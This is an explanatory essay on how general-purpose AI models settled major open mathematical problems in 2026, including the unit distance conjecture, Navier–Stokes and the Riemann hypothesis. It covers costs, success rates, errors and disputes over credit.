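Some of the 68 conjectures were much easier for GPT-6 Astra than others. Its 14 successes across repeated attempts fell on five conjectures, when they would have fallen on roughly a dozen if all 68 had been about equally hard. Ten of the 14 were on the two from the original benchmark run, which it settled every time it tried. On 56 other conjectures, it made 172 attempts without success. Trying again a few times helps with problems near the limit of a model's ability, but settling most of this list probably requires a better model or far longer attempts.

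These costs are for inference, whereas Davidson's gap concerns training compute. Placing the 68 conjectures on his scale would require the scores of several successive models and the effective compute used to train each. Four of the first five models scored zero, so there are too few nonzero scores to show how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate the easiest conjecture on the list from the hardest.

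## General-purpose models on open problems, May to November 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's favourite problems. The company had been testing the model on a collection of his problems. OpenAI (2026) described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Over the next six months OpenAI released several hundred more results, and mathematicians argued about how much in them was new.

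### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős got more pairs from the grid by rescaling it. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 12 partners at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes those distances 1, which gives about 6n pairs in total. Using the distance √325 instead raises the number of partners to 24, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways. Choosing the best distance for each size of grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Since C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of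 n, even n^0.001.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3), and neither limit had changed much since. The OpenAI model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Its proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that 0.014 works. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but as n grows, it eventually exceeds any factor the conjecture allows.

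### How number fields beat the grid

A grid point (a, b) can also stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes can be factored into numbers of this kind, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so adding it to any point moves the point by one unit. Either factor can go on top, and combining these choices for several primes gives many numbers of length 1. But each successive prime that splits in this way (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on) is larger, so the grid has to grow quickly to accommodate them.

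The model's proof avoids this by changing the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with the roots of some equation, and its degree is, roughly, the number of independent directions it has. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and simplified it in a companion paper. The version that Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give has four main steps:

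1. Take an endless sequence of number fields of increasing degree, in which one ordinary prime, such as 101, always splits into as many factors as the degree allows. In a field of degree 2f, it splits into f mirror-image pairs.
2. Each pair offers k + 1 ways to combine its two factors, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations in all. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number, but the combinations fall into a limited number of classes. Comparing those in the fullest class gives a large set of numbers of length exactly 1.
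3. Treat each number in the field as a point with a position in f planes at once, and keep the points inside a box. In these fields, a number that has length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them. Adding it to a point therefore moves the point only one unit in each plane, and usually not out of the box.
4. Discard all the planes except one. No two points land in the same place, and the unit distances remain.

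Both the number of points and the number of partners per point grow exponentially with f. For example, if there are 1,000^f points and each has 2^f partners, the number of partners is about the 0.1 power of the number of points, however large f becomes, because 2 is about 1,000^0.1. Erdős's conjecture rules out any fixed power like this.

The actual numbers are much less favourable. The number of classes and the sparseness of the points could both cancel the gain. But Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 that certain infinite sequences of fields exist. In these, both quantities grow no faster than a fixed number to the power f, so a large enough k outweighs them. In the simplest example in the companion paper, the final exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

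### What the proof borrowed

Most of the components already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument similar to step 2, though they needed only one number from it. Number theorists had counted numbers of length 1 in one fixed field. Hendrik Lenstra had used the same kind of endless sequence to construct error-correcting codes, and others had used it to pack spheres. Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow without limit is new, and they call the two lemmas behind steps 2 to 4 the key novelty.

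The companion paper also quotes some of the model's working. The model noted that the best arrangements of points might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, suggested that this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and then wrote that number fields deserved a closer look. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few of them had reason to pursue this idea.

The original proof was correct but more complicated than necessary. It used several primes, and Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough. According to Liu, Anthropic reported days after OpenAI's announcement that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Anthropic knew by then that the conjecture was false, so its result is weaker evidence about how often a model would try to disprove it.

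### Two assessments

On 16 April, Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all of Erdős's questions were trivial and neglected. He expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, but not within about a month. He was somewhat less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction.

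Bloom thought people had missed it because several unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough number theory to recognise that existing theorems would complete the argument. If each condition held for one suitable mathematician in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 10,000. A problem could then stay open for decades even if its solution wasn't especially difficult. A model with broad knowledge and plenty of time meets such conditions much more often.

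Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought AI had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He stressed that he wasn't claiming the AI had found its counterexample this way.

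Gowers also offered a way to measure the difficulty of a proof, which his research group at Cambridge had been discussing. It uses the shortest set of hints, written as k binary digits, that would let an expert reconstruct the proof in time t. An expert without the hints could try every possible set, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. Later ones might be to generalise Erdős's grid and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thought the whole set would be fairly short. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, on the number of different distances between points, would need many more hints.

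By this measure, extra attempts help less than one might expect. Ten binary digits of hints allow 1,024 possibilities and 40 allow about a trillion, so doubling the number of attempts extends a blind search by only one digit. Further progress would have to come mainly from training models to guess better. Gowers saw no obvious sign that the model searched through possible hints less efficiently than people do. He expected that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians couldn't dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

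Gowers and Bloom both thought the result was important. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians something about geometry. He thought it showed that deep number theory has more to contribute to geometry than they had suspected, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

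Other researchers quickly used the ideas. The sum-product conjecture holds that a set of n numbers must produce nearly n² different sums or nearly n² different products. Within days, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) disproved it for real numbers. Bloom and Sawin were among its four authors. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) settled the best exponent for a related question about points and lines, and credited "the decisive new idea" entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro.

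### Ten results in August

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. They ranged from geometry to quantum computing, and the model produced a Lean proof of each. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gives some of the problems' history. One result was the first improvement since 1978 to the general upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another showed that some groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetry) are not "sofic", meaning that finite structures can't approximate them in a certain way. Whether such groups exist had been an open question since 1999.

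These results impressed some specialists more than the Erdős problems had. One concerned "parallel repetition", the question of how much harder it is for two players who share quantum particles to win many copies of a game at once than to win a single copy. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on that question as a graduate student. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the new batch "hits home" in a way that earlier announcements did not.

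OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. Simon Willison read the $2,000 as the limit for each problem, but OpenAI's wording refers to all ten. The figure excludes preparing the manuscripts and writing the Lean proofs. Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

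A pseudonymous poster, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make its success rate 2%. If each failure cost as much as each success, the company would have spent $100,000 in total, or $10,000 per result. That is very close to GPT-6 Astra's cost per solution on FrontierMath Erdős, but the comparison is weak evidence because it relies on a rumour and an assumed cost.

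### The dispute over borrowed ideas

OpenAI originally said that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Within days, specialists objected that two of the most exciting results depended on recent papers that OpenAI hadn't properly cited, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof relied on an argument from his 2016 paper with a collaborator, but that OpenAI presented the argument as new. He called this research misconduct. OpenAI changed its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

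The key step in the proof about sofic groups combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary." Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by the result at first, but found it less novel once he studied it as he would a human mathematician's work. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, but that the company's publicity was exaggerated.

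A more serious complaint is that the model used unpublished work. Liu reports that researchers raised this possibility about some key ideas in the August results, but it remains unconfirmed. Anyone can check a proof against published papers, but outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. According to Smithsonian Magazine, during a later dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI first wrote that it couldn't rule out that anonymised user data had helped improve its models, then issued a firmer statement.

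The two complaints also have different implications for how hard discovery is. A model that combines published papers has done something other readers of those papers failed to do, while one that reproduces a specialist's unpublished idea may have done little more than write it up.

### Four thousand problems in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Counting each group as one success, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI's August announcement did not include enough information to calculate this rate.

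Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. But the average covers only the results OpenAI released. With nearly 11 attempts per result, the cost per result including failures would be something like $1,100 to $11,000 if failed attempts took as long as successful ones.

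The 9% also includes many results that don't fully solve the problem. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%. They also report that 42% of the groups had a complete Lean proof.

| What counts as a success | Groups of results | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
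| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row includes some special cases, so the share of problems with both a full solution and a Lean proof may be lower. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The share of problems solved could also be higher than 3.9%, because a proof not yet put into Lean may still be correct.

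OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI soon repaired another fourteen. Corrections are normal in difficult mathematics, and these 17 manuscripts are 2% of the total, but people had hardly begun to read the rest. Liu and his collaborators later found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts using OSVerify, an AI system that looks for errors in proofs. These are among selected case studies, so they don't give an error rate.

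Errors can also spread between manuscripts. One of the most important manuscripts is about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether some procedure can always determine if an equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions, and the manuscript's 62-page proof extends this to fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would undermine it.

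OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it chose the problems. A rate of 9% would be unremarkable if most were questions from the ends of recent papers, since many of those may have been open for only a year or two, but extraordinary if OpenAI favoured famous problems. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems and report that the release covers 90 of a "top 500", but AI models compiled that ranking. OpenAI gave a much higher rate, 45%, in an earlier announcement.

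At least one result, the most impressive in the release, needed more than the usual effort. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The function's important zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the line at ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The OpenAI model proved that there are none beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excluded a quarter of the strip. OpenAI said that it hadn't used its standard procedure for this result, which presumably means that the proof took far more than three hours of computing. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a single prompt can do.

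### Exact limits in November

OpenAI's release of 24 November included proofs of limits on how fast certain basic computations can be done. The best known of these settles the exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4. With that exponent, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have meant a factor of 4. OpenAI had published a method that achieves 9/4 in October, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

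The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard algorithm takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and OpenAI had narrowly beaten it in October. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) describes the full answer from November, which is that about n√(log n) steps are both sufficient and necessary in the standard model of such computations. For a million measurements, this reduces the log n factor from about 20 to about 4.5, although constant factors left out of these estimates could outweigh the saving on a real computer.

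Two more results concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when all the costs and constraints are simple sums, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. Fast algorithms already existed, but their number of steps could depend on how many digits the numbers had. OpenAI's new algorithm removes that dependence. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and OpenAI's model also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the solid's edges always connects any two corners. The simplex method, a popular linear programming algorithm, moves along these edges, so no rule for choosing the next edge can guarantee it a short path. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these two problems the big open problems in optimisation.

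The November results weaken one reason for thinking that AI has only a narrow advantage. In May, Gowers had been reassured because a lucky search might find a counterexample. But a proof that no faster method exists has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of, and a model can't do that by trying constructions until one works. Counterexamples also made up only 78 of the 372 groups in October.

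### Recombination as a route to discovery

One view is that these models combine existing ideas, and that this is enough for important discoveries. The unit distance proof applied known number theory to a question in geometry, and the proof about sofic groups combined two recent papers. For the result on the zeta function, the model devised a new sieve (a way of counting numbers by filtering out the others), but its manuscript describes the main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one reaction that rates the result's originality as "nothing much". But the mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

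There is plenty of room for this kind of discovery. If mathematics contained 10,000 useful techniques, there would be about 50 million pairs. No one knows more than a small fraction of the techniques well, and specialists in different fields rarely discuss their methods with each other, so most pairs would be untried. Dwarkesh Patel had asked why models with so much knowledge never connected two facts to make a discovery. By the summer of 2026 they clearly did, and the unit distance proof is the kind of connection he was asking about.

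Others think some of the proofs contain the models' own ideas. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, thought the unit distance proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". A smaller result from the same spring may be a better example. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years, all following Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. The model used a different approach and proved it in less than a page. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes Jared Lichtman of Stanford, who considered it a proof from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs. The researchers who credited GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea in their own paper also had little reason to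 exaggerate its contribution.

Neither view is easy to refute. Guth and Katz's proof also used existing tools from elsewhere, but Gowers was impressed by how surprising those tools were in that setting and how many surprises the proof needed. His measure makes the disagreement a matter of degree. A model trained on a broad literature can find a proof that needs two or three unexpected choices if it searches long enough, but it may not find one that needs twenty.

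On the evidence up to November, I think the strong form of the sceptics' claim is wrong. Chollet's account of interpolation suggests that models should do well only close to what they have read, but the model's proof connected geometry and the theory of number fields, which had not been close before. A weaker form of the claim survives, because many of the best-documented successes required few surprising steps. Bloom also told Physics World in May that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field in which progress often consists of finding the right definitions. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, but its results answered questions that people had already stated.

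## The most famous problems: Navier–Stokes, Riemann and four-dimensional spheres

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Over the next 26 years, people working without AI solved only one of them (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). In the autumn of 2026 AI helped to solve two more: the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and the Riemann hypothesis. AI also disproved two well-known conjectures that were not on the Clay list, the Jacobian conjecture in July and the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions in December. All four were settled within seven months of the unit distance conjecture, though AI should have solved them last if the problems that the most people had failed to solve were also the hardest for machines.

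### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, so two different inputs give different outputs if they are close enough together. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that such a map must be reversible everywhere, so that no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

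In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. From three numbers x, y and z, the map calculates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and anyone can check the other two lines by hand. According to Liu, the proof checker Isabelle confirmed the counterexample within a day.

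Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For polynomials of this size, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map, and mathematicians have since explained it geometrically, so a lucky search of the kind Gowers had imagined probably doesn't explain the discovery. The result is less important than the conjecture's fame suggests because, as Liu notes, experts mostly care about the case of two variables, which is still open.

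### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowing up. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent blowup by evening out the motion.

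The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Under A and B, a flow without outside force stays smooth forever, while under C and D, a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on it. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved C and D. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, and the force creates a vortex that spirals inward while becoming longer and thinner. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite.

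The difficult part is keeping the force smooth. For any motion at all, the equations give the force that would produce it:

force = acceleration + momentum carried by the flow + pressure gradient − viscous friction

A fluid motion that blows up normally needs a force that blows up too. In OpenAI's vortex, the terms on the right side of the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

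OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. The model had been in training for four days. Staff assigned groups of agents to every open Clay problem, and for Navier–Stokes they gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others. They also assigned some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, showing that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.

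Staff then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. Liu says the Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long.

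TechSpot puts the cost at millions of dollars, about 10,000 times the roughly $200 OpenAI had spent on finding each of its August results. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes and another 170 billion on the other problems. They solved none of the other five open Clay problems, though most of the agents had only a few days to try.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years of full-time research. No single agent had to follow a plan for more than four days. This counts against the horizon-length argument, at least for problems where agents can divide the work and check one another's results.

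Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranks the proof well above any earlier AI proof in importance. Liu is less impressed, because specialists expected the version of the problem with a force to be much easier than the one without, and found it less interesting. Both judgements seem reasonable. The proof answers the question as the Clay Institute wrote it, but most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without a force.

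### How independent the discovery was

The agents' proof follows a strategy that people had developed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to build a flow that blows up in stages. Each stage adds a small, rapidly varying ripple. The larger motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next stage begins. According to Tao (2026), their version needed a force that was not completely smooth. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, extended the method to smooth forces for several fluid equations, including Euler's, with significant help from AI.

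Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about this work and then used its model to finish the problem with a single prompt, Scientific American reported. OpenAI says it used several rounds of prompts. OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem with a completely different method. He acknowledged that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's but denied that their work had influenced it (Scientific American).

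How much the agents discovered depends on what they knew at the start. Gowers measures a problem's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need. By that measure, knowing which of the four statements to prove is worth only two bits, and OpenAI tried all four anyway. A rumour that somebody had solved the problem therefore saved the agents very little searching, whereas knowing the method would have saved them far more. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their own work.

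Even on OpenAI's account, the proof is better evidence that AI can complete an extremely difficult strategy than that it can invent one. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that OpenAI listed only itself as the manuscript's author, which makes it impossible to tell where the strategy came from and what the staff and the agents each contributed. Buckmaster had been more forthcoming, saying that neither he, Alpöge nor any language model had invented the programme, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for it.

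### Navier–Stokes without a force

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They used AI heavily, but specialists already thought their strategy might work, according to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The strategy is to find a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales.

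The equations allow this because a half-size copy of any flow is also a valid flow if it moves twice as fast. The copy then goes through the same motions in a quarter of the time. Suppose the first cycle takes one second and each later cycle is a half-size copy of the one before. The cycles take 1, 1/4, 1/16 seconds and so on, which adds up to 4/3 seconds. The speed doubles infinitely many times before then. (The actual proof need not use a factor of two.)

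A computer can find such a flow only approximately. To turn the approximation into a proof, mathematicians calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. For example, they replace 1/3 with the range from 0.333 to 0.334 and carry the range through every later step, so they know how large the error can be. They then prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. Buckmaster had given a talk on this kind of proof in July, and theHigherGeometer later posted the abstract. So the people supplied the general approach, and AI helped them carry it out.

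Liu says the Lean proof is about 600,000 lines long. The pair and Matei Coiculescu also proved blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, the problem that OpenAI's agents had solved in September. Tao considers the Euler paper readable and the Navier–Stokes paper only "technically human-readable", though its general strategy is clear.

Lean also changed how the competing teams announced their results. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes mathematicians using a Lean proof as a time-stamp to establish who was first, then writing a proper explanation later. In September Buckmaster had held back one result because the Lean proof wasn't finished.

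### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would limit the error to roughly the square root of x. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function limits the error in that case to about 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹², ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases. TechSpot reports that after the result, Tao suggested a team of humans and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

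Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November, the same day as the Navier–Stokes result. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The method also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern how primes are distributed in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7.

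The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The library already contained this statement, and experts had examined it carefully.
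2. The files compile. Dozens of people ran them and got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the library's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several independently written programs checked the steps, and two of these programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

The first and third checks guard against the mismatched statements that affected some of AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős results. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the final results depend.

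On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. The readable edition has about 300,000, not much more than OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes with a force. The new proof passed the same kinds of checks. Claude had therefore written far more in the first version than the theorems need, much as OpenAI's model had with the unit distance proof.

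### What Alpöge chose and what Claude suggested

Lean can't establish who contributed which idea, so the main evidence is Alpöge's own account. He chose the problem, which he had planned as a student to work on decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He also chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems.

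Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero that counts 20 times at every point, there can be at most 50 points. The limit gets stronger if the number of repeats, called the multiplicity, grows faster than the degree.

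Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, because mathematicians normally detect it by differentiating, and whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge had two ideas, one of them new, that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a full version of the problem where they might work again. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function into another function with a different kind of symmetry. Claude proposed that the chain's length should grow as the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum of a million terms would need about 1,000 lifts. Maier calls this the decisive idea.

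The work lasted from 6 October to 16 November. By the end, Claude was using mathematics that Alpöge didn't know well, and he says he hasn't mastered large parts of the proof. He works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut, so one might suspect him of exaggerating Claude's role. But he has also given up credit for the central idea in what may be the most famous proof of the century, which few mathematicians would do lightly.

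Alpöge decided where to look, so his account is compatible with Gary Marcus's view that AI could not have reached the proof without him. But Claude found something there that he hadn't expected, which is much harder to reconcile with the claim that models only carry out people's ideas. The chain of theta lifts is still a recombination, since it adapts known tools to imitate a known method, but apparently no specialist had thought of it.

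### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere. A four-dimensional sphere is the equivalent surface in five-dimensional space. Topologists regard two spaces as the same if one can be matched with the other continuously, without tearing or gluing. A smooth match also forbids creases and corners. An exotic sphere can be matched with the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. John Milnor discovered in 1956 that exotic spheres exist in seven dimensions. The smooth Poincaré conjecture was that there are none in four dimensions.

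In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres. It proved the main result in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The original Poincaré conjecture concerns three dimensions. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003, and it is the only Clay problem that people have solved without AI.

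Like the Jacobian result, this is a counterexample, and a single exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture. But a few lines of arithmetic can't verify that a sphere is exotic, because the proof has to rule out every possible smooth match with the ordinary sphere. A lucky search couldn't do that, just as it couldn't have proved November's limit on matrix multiplication.

### Guided work and single prompts

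Most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt to one agent. The company's staff did more for Navier–Stokes, but mainly as managers. They chose the problems, moved agents to the most promising one and passed ideas between groups, using Codex to gather those ideas. Alpöge gave Claude mathematical guidance on the Riemann hypothesis for six weeks, choosing which method to imitate and which simplified case to learn from.

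Alpöge's other results also suggest that such guidance helps. In August, he and two colleagues used Claude to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. 668 had been the smallest unresolved size since 2005. Later that month, he directed an internal version of Claude as it constructed a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. With the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, that makes five celebrated results in five months. Alpöge had access to models that outsiders couldn't use, but many of his colleagues presumably did too.

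By Gowers's measure, if Alpöge's choices amounted to 20 binary digits of hints, a blind search without them would take about a million times as many attempts. Models don't search blindly, so the guidance probably saved much less than that. OpenAI's agents had tried the Riemann hypothesis in September without such guidance and failed, but they used a different model and had only a few days.

A fair comparison would give the same model the same problem with and without an expert. No one can run that test on a new model that has read the published proof. The results so far suggest that specialists' guidance was still valuable for the hardest problems in November 2026. They don't establish that it was necessary, and the exotic spheres appeared only two weeks later.

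### P versus NP

Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Suppose someone has to divide 100 large numbers into two groups with equal totals. Checking a proposed division takes about 100 additions, but there are about 6 × 10²⁹ possible divisions. P versus NP, another Clay problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a fast method for finding them. Most researchers think the answer is no, which they write as P ≠ NP. To prove this, someone would have to show that for at least one such problem no fast method can exist.

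Quanta Magazine still listed P versus NP as open on 3 December 2026, in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, an article about an algebraic relative of the problem. OpenAI's agents had been among those that tried to solve P versus NP in September.

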